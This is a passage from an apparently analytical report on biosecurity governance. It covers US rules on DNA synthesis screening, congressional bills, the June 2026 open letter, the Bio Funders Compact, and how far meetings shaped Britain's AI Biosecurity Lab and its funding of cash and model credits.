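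California acted on purchasing before the federal government did. The University of California's *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products* advised researchers on AB 1963, a state measure about where they should buy such equipment or products. Members of Congress introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act in July 2023, a month before NTI's workshop. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) credits it as the first bill to propose mandatory screening standards.

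### IBBIS and the 2024 framework

NTI had worked on screening well before it started a forum on AI. In 2020, NTI and the World Economic Forum called for a common screening tool that suppliers anywhere could use. NTI then brought together technical experts from industry and academia to work out what the tool should do and who should run it. These consultations led to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation that started work in Geneva in 2024.

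IBBIS offers free, open-source screening software, so small suppliers don't have to buy or write their own. Tessa Alexanian spent several years building the software, promoting it around the world and advising officials on policy, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). In November 2026 she moved to Sentinel Bio to run its DNA security programme.

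Screening software needs regular repair. Microsoft researchers found a weakness in it and helped to fix it. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies shipped the fixes before the study appeared in October 2025. IBBIS now vets people who ask for the sensitive details.

In the United States, President Biden's AI order of October 2023 made screening a condition of federal funding. HHS updated its voluntary guidance the same month. The new version covers record-keeping and benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. ASPR, the department's preparedness office, still publishes this version. On 29 April 2024, the White House science office, OSTP, released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which it presented as a way to manage the risks of AI.

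From 26 April 2025, agencies that fund the life sciences were to require their researchers to buy only from suppliers that stated they followed the framework. Researchers could look for this statement on a supplier's website (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Customers*, 2025). Suppliers had to screen every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, but could choose their own software (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, guidance for suppliers, 2025). The main weakness was that suppliers vouched for their own compliance.

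Universities decided for themselves how far to apply the rule. Texas A&M University's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) extended it to all the university's life science research, whoever paid for it, including work the university supported abroad. A rule about federal grants can therefore reach privately funded work if a university finds a single purchasing policy simpler. Rutgers strongly recommended buying from members of the suppliers' consortium.

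### Eighteen months of waiting

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January, but he kept the aim of screening and some of the wording. OSTP had asked in 2024 for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and Trump's order uses the same phrase in a passage that the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) quoted in its advice to OSTP.

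Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further. It said all institutions with federal research funding should use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government should enforce this instead of trusting suppliers' own statements. It also called for suppliers to share information about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers, and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate AI models for national security risks, including biological ones.

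Advocates were asking for much the same. In July 2025, ARI advised OSTP to replace self-attestation with audits and testing (ARI, 2025). It also wanted Congress to make screening mandatory by law, because companies may not invest in it if they expect the next president to drop the rule. By January 2026, screening also appeared in a federal research budget memo and the final report of a congressional biotechnology commission. Five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress had written to the White House supporting mandatory standards.

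Despite all this, the replacement framework was a year late by August 2026. In the notice on its *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR still promised an update "once the new framework is available". The White House had meanwhile issued a separate policy on high-risk biological research, which called for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

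The delay caused a practical problem for suppliers. The 2024 framework was due to widen its definition of a sequence of concern on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would then have to look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from an organism on a government list. On 2 October, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that officials had still not issued the promised guidance on how to do this.

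Suppliers needed that guidance because screening results depend on how a "sequence of concern" is defined. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) ran several screening tools on the same set of sequences from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When the tools disagreed about a sequence, usually only one differed from the rest. The team traced these disagreements to different definitions of a sequence of concern or differences in how the software worked. Two suppliers could therefore treat the same order differently without either making a mistake.

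### The open letter of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress, published an open letter to legislators. The full text and signatures are in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Its two requests were for laws that would:

- make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and makers of synthesis machines, screen requests and verify customers
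- make suppliers keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed the first check

Suppliers screen each order mostly in isolation, so they can miss a risk that is only apparent across several orders. The requested records would let investigators examine those orders together afterwards. The signatories also argued that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone could trace it to them.

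The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, or NSCEB (2026), which Congress created to advise it, counted 69 signatories, the same number as on the letter's main list. Another list of more than 50 names includes many university biologists.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed, along with Meta's chief AI officer. So did Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*; Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies; and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a group known for openly available models. The suppliers that signed included Twist Bioscience and Ansa. People who disagree this much about AI rarely sign the same request, but the text was easier for them to support because it described the evidence on present threats as "genuinely mixed".

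Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial" in an interview for *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He hoped the letter would show Congress that AI companies and DNA suppliers wanted the same law.

Many signatories already knew the field's meetings well. Some belong to NTI's forum, and others had spoken out against biological weapons at Asilomar in 2025 or backed the protein designers' purchasing pledge. The organisers also added many people from outside these groups, including technology investors, economists and lawyers.

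### The bill in Congress

The letter's organisers wanted Congress to pass the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 29 January 2026 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers. It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and require a review of all federal biosecurity powers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

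The bill would apply to every supplier that sells to US customers, and would require audits and tests in which someone tries to get past the screening. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in favour of mandatory screening, also describes three other bills. One would have NIST develop technical standards, and the other two would set screening requirements in different ways. Despite wide agreement on the goal, there is no agreed text.

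Fleetwood, in *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, opposes the Cotton-Klobuchar bill and gives its maximum penalties as $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. He objects that the government would control the sequences that scientists need for vaccines as well as those an attacker might want. These sequences do overlap, but a vaccine laboratory could still order them by showing that it has a legitimate use, and the bill allows exemptions for material that is clearly harmless. The objection would be more serious if checks took weeks during an outbreak.

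Neither chamber had passed a bill by 12 November 2026. That day, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urged sponsors to merge the Senate bill, S. 3741, with a House bill, H.R. 10197. NTI's target was early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill still pending then lapses, so supporters would have to reintroduce it.

Some legislators had also wondered whether the White House could act without new legislation. On 24 June, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to OSTP to ask whether it was considering tighter rules and what extra legal authority it needed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). The policy issued in November covered little beyond federally funded work.

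### The rules of November 2026

On 5 November the White House released the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which replaces the 2024 framework. NTI notes that the policy came 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. Agencies will phase it in over 340 days, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

Under the policy, anyone who receives federal life science funding, directly or through another organisation, may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that NIST has verified and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

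Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant orders part of a virus's genome in 2028 for vaccine research. The laboratory has to choose a certified supplier, which confirms the customer's identity and runs the sequence through verified software. If the software flags the order, the software's provider reports it to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier asks what the laboratory is working on and makes its own report if it still has concerns. An investigator could look up the order as late as 2036.

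Similar rules apply to benchtop machines. A new machine must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, and it can work offline only under limited conditions that NIST has checked. The 2024 framework covered the sale of such machines but did not include these requirements.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | Cotton-Klobuchar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases it covers | Researchers with federal life science funding | The same group, including those funded through another organisation | All US customers |
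| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Certification, with software that NIST has verified | Audits and tests |
| Enforcement | Conditions on grants | Loss of funding, with a ban of up to five years | Fines |
| Status | Replaced | In full force from October 2027 | Not passed by 12 November 2026 |

The government can enforce the policy through the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. A university that takes grant money while breaking the rules could face a case under the Act. Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

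### Why the praise was tempered

*Science* reported "tempered praise from biosecurity experts", according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. 王 (2026) relayed the experts' comments to Chinese readers in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy as a start that would make misuse harder. Both had signed the June letter, so they already favoured screening.

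Their main complaint was that the policy leaves out companies and individuals without federal money, who can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Many suppliers will probably screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Esvelt nevertheless hoped the policy would push suppliers to screen every customer.

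He also found some of the wording vague and worried about the 50-nucleotide minimum, because shorter orders aren't screened and each supplier sees only its own sales. Monrad and colleagues, who called the policy a big step, agree that screening has to cover shorter pieces as laboratory methods improve. They also warn that AI agents may make current screening inadequate unless it is updated. Their organization, a funder, has promoted screening for years, but they say they would give it a lower priority if it stopped working well.

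NIST may not have enough money for its duties under the policy. It has about a year to write the standards, maintain the definition of sequences of concern, verify the software and test suppliers. The policy makes this work "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that the money would arrive. If NIST falls behind, agencies will have to delay the rule or accept suppliers that nobody has properly tested.

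A future president could also rewrite the policy, as Trump did with Biden's framework. NTI and ARI both want a law for that reason.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, much as the United States had in 2010, but with newer technology in mind. The European Commission included screening in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. An EU law could bind suppliers directly, whereas the US policy works through customers' grants. But the European Parliament and member governments must first agree on the text, and companies will then need time to comply.

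*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares these efforts with New Zealand's and suggests that US rules may spread without a treaty. A foreign supplier that wants American customers would have to meet American standards, and it might then screen all its customers. This seems plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only in its own country would have no such incentive.

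### Objections and replies

**Cost.** Screening costs money and, as Gronvall pointed out, still takes a specialist's time. Esvelt expects the new policy to add a great deal of work for university biosafety officers too. IBBIS's free software helps small suppliers with automated screening, but they still have to investigate customers themselves. A universal rule would at least stop companies from gaining an advantage by skipping screening. Monrad and colleagues include low cost and little delay for honest customers among their goals for 2030, and legislators could ask NIST to measure both.

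**Privacy.** A sequence can reveal a company's next product, and records kept for eight years are a target for thieves. Legitimate virologists may also dislike having a routine order reported to the FBI. Many large suppliers already keep such records, so the rule would change less than it appears to. Still, a group at Asilomar in 2025 sensibly wanted the records kept confidential and opened only under set conditions. Congress could write those conditions into the law and set penalties for leaks.

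According to 王, Gronvall complained that the policy has force only in the United States. US grant holders must use a certified supplier, wherever the supplier is based, but people abroad without US funding can ignore the policy. NTI wants the law to also cover US suppliers' sales to foreign customers. This would prevent American companies from becoming the source of dangerous DNA, but it wouldn't affect foreign companies selling to foreign buyers. Free software and the agreement between American and Chinese experts on mandatory screening may help more with those sales.

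The policy applies to new benchtop machines, but many older ones are already in use. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but does not require it, and Gronvall thinks this leaves a real risk. Monrad and colleagues could not find anyone who works full-time on securing these machines. A funder could support someone to do this fairly cheaply, and a government could pay for the trade-ins.

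The June letter called for new legal duties for DNA suppliers but asked nothing of AI developers. A company whose model gives dangerous advice has an obvious interest in presenting suppliers as the place to stop an attack. However, the suppliers had wanted these duties before the AI companies joined in, and the larger AI companies also have their own safeguards. Still, a screening law does not address what the models can do, even if AI companies support it.

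Hopkins raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules it must follow. The people who understand screening best often sell screening tools. Kevin Flyangolts of Aclid, for example, signed the June letter and co-wrote the comparison of tools with a NIST scientist. The comparison needed vendors like him because only they could run and explain their software. But once suppliers may use only products that NIST approves, NIST will need to keep vendors out of its approval decisions.

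People can alter a pathogen without ordering new DNA, and Gronvall calls screening one tool among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### What the meetings contributed

The idea of mandatory screening predates the AIxBio meetings. Federal advisers asked for screening guidelines in 2006, and Gronvall proposed tying screening to federal grants long before 2023. A bill to make screening mandatory was already in Congress when NTI's first report on AI came out in October 2023. The shared phrase in the 2024 framework and Trump's 2025 order suggests that officials worked mainly from earlier government documents.

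The evidence of influence is much stronger for NTI's consultations on screening. Experts recommended a shared tool and an organisation to run it, and IBBIS now fills that role. Its software is in use, and a former staff member advised governments on their rules. But the consultations began as a project on DNA, before the recent alarm about chatbots, and NTI kept working on them for years.

The biotechnology commission (NSCEB) also has a documented link to the Senate bill, which it says reflects parts of a recommendation in its April 2025 report. The commission has an interest in claiming influence, but it can name the recommendation, and Congress created it to give this kind of advice. Most organisers of private meetings have no comparable route to a legislator.

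Hopkins traces the political momentum for screening to bipartisan concern about national security, support from industry and a series of biosecurity incidents. Meetings may have strengthened the first two by letting officials and suppliers discover that they wanted similar rules. The two think tanks behind the letter and the funder Sentinel Bio probably did more, as part of an organised campaign with staff, money and a specific bill to promote. In June 2026 the Institute for Progress published a detailed strategy for DNA security, which Sentinel also describes as its own work. In the same week as the letter, NSCEB told its readers about OpenAI's support for the Senate bill.

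Worry about AI changed the timing. HHS's guidance had been voluntary for 13 years when Biden's order on AI made screening a condition of grants. That worry gave officials who had paid little attention to DNA suppliers a reason to consider them, and briefings such as Casagrande's in April 2023 may have helped. No published document traces the screening requirement to a particular briefing or meeting, so the link remains a reasonable guess.

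A law would make experts' influence on the rules easier to trace. Before issuing binding rules, the Commerce Department would normally have to publish a draft, invite comments and explain its response, much as HHS did in 2010. If experts met during the comment period and submitted a joint proposal, anyone could compare it with the draft and the final rule.

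## How meetings steer research funding and new institutions

Some funders of AIxBio work attend the meetings, so recommendations can reach them directly. A foundation can approve a grant without anyone else's consent, and in much less time than the 18 months the US government spent replacing one set of rules on synthetic DNA.

### How a meeting can move money

A meeting or its organiser can draw a donor's attention to work that nobody is doing. For example, Sentinel Bio paid for the managed-access framework that NTI had called for in 2024. Sentinel's chief executive belongs to NTI's forum, so the two organisations had many chances to discuss the idea. Outsiders cannot tell whether the forum's meetings led to the grant or NTI simply applied for it.

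Meetings also introduce donors to researchers. A foundation with a small staff can learn over two days who understands a problem and who works well with others. This favours people who get invited. If small academic toolmakers and scientists from poor countries do not attend, they may miss out on the grants that follow.

Sometimes a meeting provides outside support for a decision that someone at a donor organization already wanted to make. Suppose a foundation employee wants to fund better DNA screening, but her board is doubtful. A report in which 30 experts recommend screening could win the board over. The foundation might then cite the report when it announces the grant, which would make the meeting seem more influential than it was, because the employee already had the idea.

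Meetings have their most lasting effect when one funder sets conditions that others copy, as the NIH did after the 1975 Asilomar conference. Private funders have tried something similar.

### The Bio Funders Compact

NTI and CEPI launched the International Bio Funders Compact on 20 June 2024 at a health security conference in Sydney, according to CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024). A funder sees a project before the work starts, when it is easiest to change. But many funders do not review biosecurity rigorously, and private ones often have few safeguards or none, according to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*. Those that sign make five promises:

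- to review the biosecurity and biosafety of proposals before funding them
- to check later whether the researchers they fund follow good practice
- to write a plan for carrying out the pledge
- to put a particular person or team in charge of the reviews
- to share good ways of assessing and reducing risk with other funders

Suppose a university team asks a signatory funder for money to train a design tool on virus data. The reviewer might ask what the finished tool could do, who could download it, and whether less sensitive data would work as well. The funder could then offer the money on condition that the team hosts the tool on its own computers and checks who uses it. A year later, the funder would check whether the team had done so.

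NTI published guidance in 2025 to help funders recognise proposals that need this kind of attention. Neither the guidance nor the pledge requires funders to reject any proposal. Each signatory writes its own plan, and NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) lists ways to ensure compliance only as examples.

In August 2026 NTI listed only three signatories to the pledge: CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. All three had joined at the launch, although NTI had written in 2025 of "a growing coalition of funders". More funders may be attending its meetings, but attendance doesn't commit them to anything. The pledge probably matters most for CEPI, which pays for laboratory work on dangerous diseases. Sentinel exists to reduce biological risks, so it was unlikely to fund reckless experiments anyway. The list includes no government research agencies and none of the largest health foundations.

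NTI and CEPI also run the Bio Funders Forum, where funders can compare methods. NTI reported that participants at the first meeting discussed requiring DNA screening in future grant agreements. The second meeting, held online on 9 May 2025, brought together non-governmental funders, according to NTI's *Biological research funders prioritize stronger biosecurity and biosafety practices*.

The screening idea has become more useful since then. The US policy of November 2026 covers only people and organisations that receive federal money. A private foundation could require its grant holders to buy from certified suppliers, which would close part of that gap without a new law. The foundation could copy most of the wording from the federal policy, and it wouldn't need its own inspectors because NIST is supposed to check the screening software.

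### What the philanthropies have paid for

In June 2024 CEPI described Sentinel Bio as a new fund that would launch soon. Since then, Sentinel has helped pay for Active Site's trial and Epoch's counts of safeguards, and has helped organise the 2025 workshop on protein design. It also runs a programme on DNA security.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a much larger funder with interests well beyond biology. It recommended one of the gifts that funded RAND's research on AI and biosecurity.

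Most of this money is hard to trace to a meeting. Active Site's trial addressed a question that experts had argued about since at least 2023, but too many people were asking it to credit the idea to any single workshop. Epoch's counts filled an obvious gap in the evidence, which a funder could have noticed by reading.

Governments are more likely to cite their own strategies. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026), for a biosecurity funding competition held that year, refer applicants to the country's 2023 Biological Security Strategy. The slides list work to reduce the risk of someone using AI to develop a biological weapon among the strategy's successes.

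### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. In *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the Cabinet Office calls it the world's first organisation devoted to AI and biosecurity. The lab will initially work on detecting new biological threats earlier and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster.

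Hindustan Times reported that the lab would also make sure AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Neither of its initial tasks, however, involves testing chatbots or restricting what they can do. The AI Security Institute already tests advanced models, and it will get an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The lab is the largest part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The other £65 million will strengthen disease surveillance and pay for countermeasures against the pathogens the government considers most important. The initiative also involves the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The medicines regulator will work with the lab on how to regulate drugs designed by AI.

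| Contributor | What it will provide | Could it pay a scientist's salary? |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Yes |
| OpenAI | £100 million in compute and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense | No |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support | No |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research, and possibly access to Gemini and its scientific models | No |
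| Basecamp Research, a British company | Access to its AI models for biology, and technical expertise | No |

The lab will be an independent non-profit, whereas the AI Security Institute is a government agency. The Cabinet Office wants the lab to hire from industry and universities and to work as fast as a company. As a non-profit, it can also take philanthropic gifts, which the government hopes to attract. A scientific advisory committee will include people from academia, industry and charities, but the government has yet to give details. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the announcement named no director, site or start date.

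It also gave no period for the £100 million, which makes the sum hard to judge. It would be £25 million a year over four years, or £10 million a year over ten.

#### Did a meeting lead to the lab?

The Cabinet Office does not mention a meeting or expert consultation behind the lab. It says the lab will build on the *UK Biological Security Strategy*, in which the government promised a Biosecurity Leadership Council to work with businesses and other organisations. The council could have discussed the idea for the lab, but there is no public evidence that it did.

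Experts had proposed a similar body years earlier. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, recommended a National Institute for Biological Security that would work alongside government on the worst threats, whatever their origin. Later, the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* urged ministers to test airport wastewater for new pathogens and introduce strong safeguards on DNA synthesis. The government has not credited either institute with the lab.

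A private meeting in 2023 has a better, though indirect, claim to have shaped a new institution. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street, and later recalled that the speed of progress had surprised even them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the AI Security Institute to that conversation. Sunak announced the institute that November at Bletchley Park, and the government now cites it as a model for how the lab should recruit and how much freedom it should have. The meeting therefore probably helped create an institution that Britain is now copying, but its subject was AI in general rather than biological threats.

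The lab also fits a wider government strategy, which Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes as setting up institutions outside existing departments to study and use different aspects of AI. A new institute on the economics of AI is another example. A government with that strategy, worried about both pandemics and AI, might well have created the lab without advice from a biosecurity workshop.

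#### Why credits are not cash

The Cabinet Office advertised "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments", but the lab can spend only a third of the total as it likes. Some journalists, including Paul in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, treated the total as a single budget.

A lab can use model credits to run the company's models, but not to hire a virologist or buy a DNA sequencer. The credits also cost the company less than their face value. If OpenAI charged £10 for work that cost it £4 in electricity and computer time, £100 million in credits would cost it £40 million. (These prices are invented, and the real costs are not public.) Anthropic promised "up to" £100 million, so it may give less.

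Credits can also influence what the lab does. Suppose its scientists find that testing more sewage would detect outbreaks sooner than running a better model. The model would be almost free, while the extra testing would come out of the £100 million, so they might sensibly choose the model anyway. By the time the credits ran out, the lab's software might depend on that company's products, and the government would have to pay for them or rebuild the software.

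Access is different because money alone may not buy it. OpenAI checks who may use its specialised biology model, and its ordinary models refuse to answer some questions that vaccine researchers need to ask. A lab with trusted access could therefore do work that a richer organisation without it could not. Credits save a lab money if it would otherwise have paid for the computing. The companies' contributions could be very useful, but adding them to government funding as if the two were equivalent would be misleading.

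Companies are making more gifts of this kind. Earlier in October, Nvidia pledged $250 million, also in computing power, to British AI safety research, Stan reported.

### Investing in defensive start-ups

AI companies can also buy shares in businesses that work on biodefense. OpenAI reportedly took part in a $30 million funding round for Valthos, a start-up that develops AI to identify and counter biological threats. A start-up can hire engineers quickly and may build a product that a university group would not finish. Investors who expect to get their money back may also put in far more than a charity could.

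The main difference between an investment and a grant is that an investor expects a financial return. Governments are the most likely customers for biodefense, so anyone who invests in it gains when governments spend more. The requests to governments in OpenAI's action plan could therefore benefit the company both as an investor and as a seller of models. Private investors also rarely explain how they found a company, so an investment is harder to trace to a meeting than a grant is.

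Investors have little reason to pay for work that nobody will buy. A study showing that a popular detection method fails could save a government millions, but it would produce nothing to sell, so donors and governments have to pay for that kind of research.

### Too few funders

A few donors and companies now pay for much of the evidence on AIxBio, some of the meetings about it, and several of the proposed remedies. Sentinel Bio has supported all three. OpenAI and Anthropic, through the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial with novices, and both will supply models to Britain's lab.

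Reid noted that Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's adviser on AI. This shows how small the group of people involved is, though not that Clifford had any part in creating the lab.

A greater danger than a donor falsifying a result is that everyone will overlook the same thing. A foundation that worries about extreme pandemics will tend to fund people who share the worry, and those people will then write the background papers for the next workshop. A scientist who thinks the risk is exaggerated may struggle to find funding for a study that could prove it. Researchers may also hesitate to criticise a funder when they have only two or three others to turn to.

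Active Site's trial is some evidence against the strongest version of this worry. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which represents companies that would benefit if chatbots looked safe, and Sentinel, which has more reason to expect danger. The result did not clearly favor either side. Other studies would also benefit from having funders with different interests.

Donors can also reply that someone has to fund this work, and governments often have not. This argument is strong in the United States after the White House cut its pandemic and health security staff. A philanthropy can pay former officials to keep doing research, but it cannot give them classified intelligence or the power to order an agency to act. OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-Rosalind also does little for a government office with no staff left to use it.

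Britain is a weaker example of a shortage of public money. In June 2025 the government announced £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre in Surrey, which will work mainly on animal diseases, according to its *Greater security delivered for the British people*. That is ten times the public money for the AI lab. The government could have paid for the lab's computing, but it would still have needed the companies' consent to buy the same access.

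### What funders could disclose

Most funders could reveal much more without helping an attacker. For each grant, a foundation could publish the amount, the purpose and where the idea came from. If it came from a workshop, the foundation could name the workshop and say whether it had funded it or sent staff. Readers could then tell whether the foundation had helped to write the recommendation it was acting on.

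Signatories of the Bio Funders Compact could report each year how many proposals they reviewed, how many they changed and how many they rejected for safety reasons. They would not need to describe the rejected projects, since the descriptions might give someone ideas for misuse. If a funder reviewed 200 proposals and changed none, other funders would have reason to ask whether its applicants were very careful or its review was very weak.

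Britain's lab can set its rules before it opens. It could publish the credits' expiry date, the price the companies used to value them, and how much of them its scientists use each year. It could also state whether OpenAI and Anthropic may see results before publication, and whether the lab may publish a finding that a rival's model or an older method works better. Advisory committee members could declare any shares, grants or free model access they have received. The government could write all of this into the funding agreement while the companies still want the publicity of joining.
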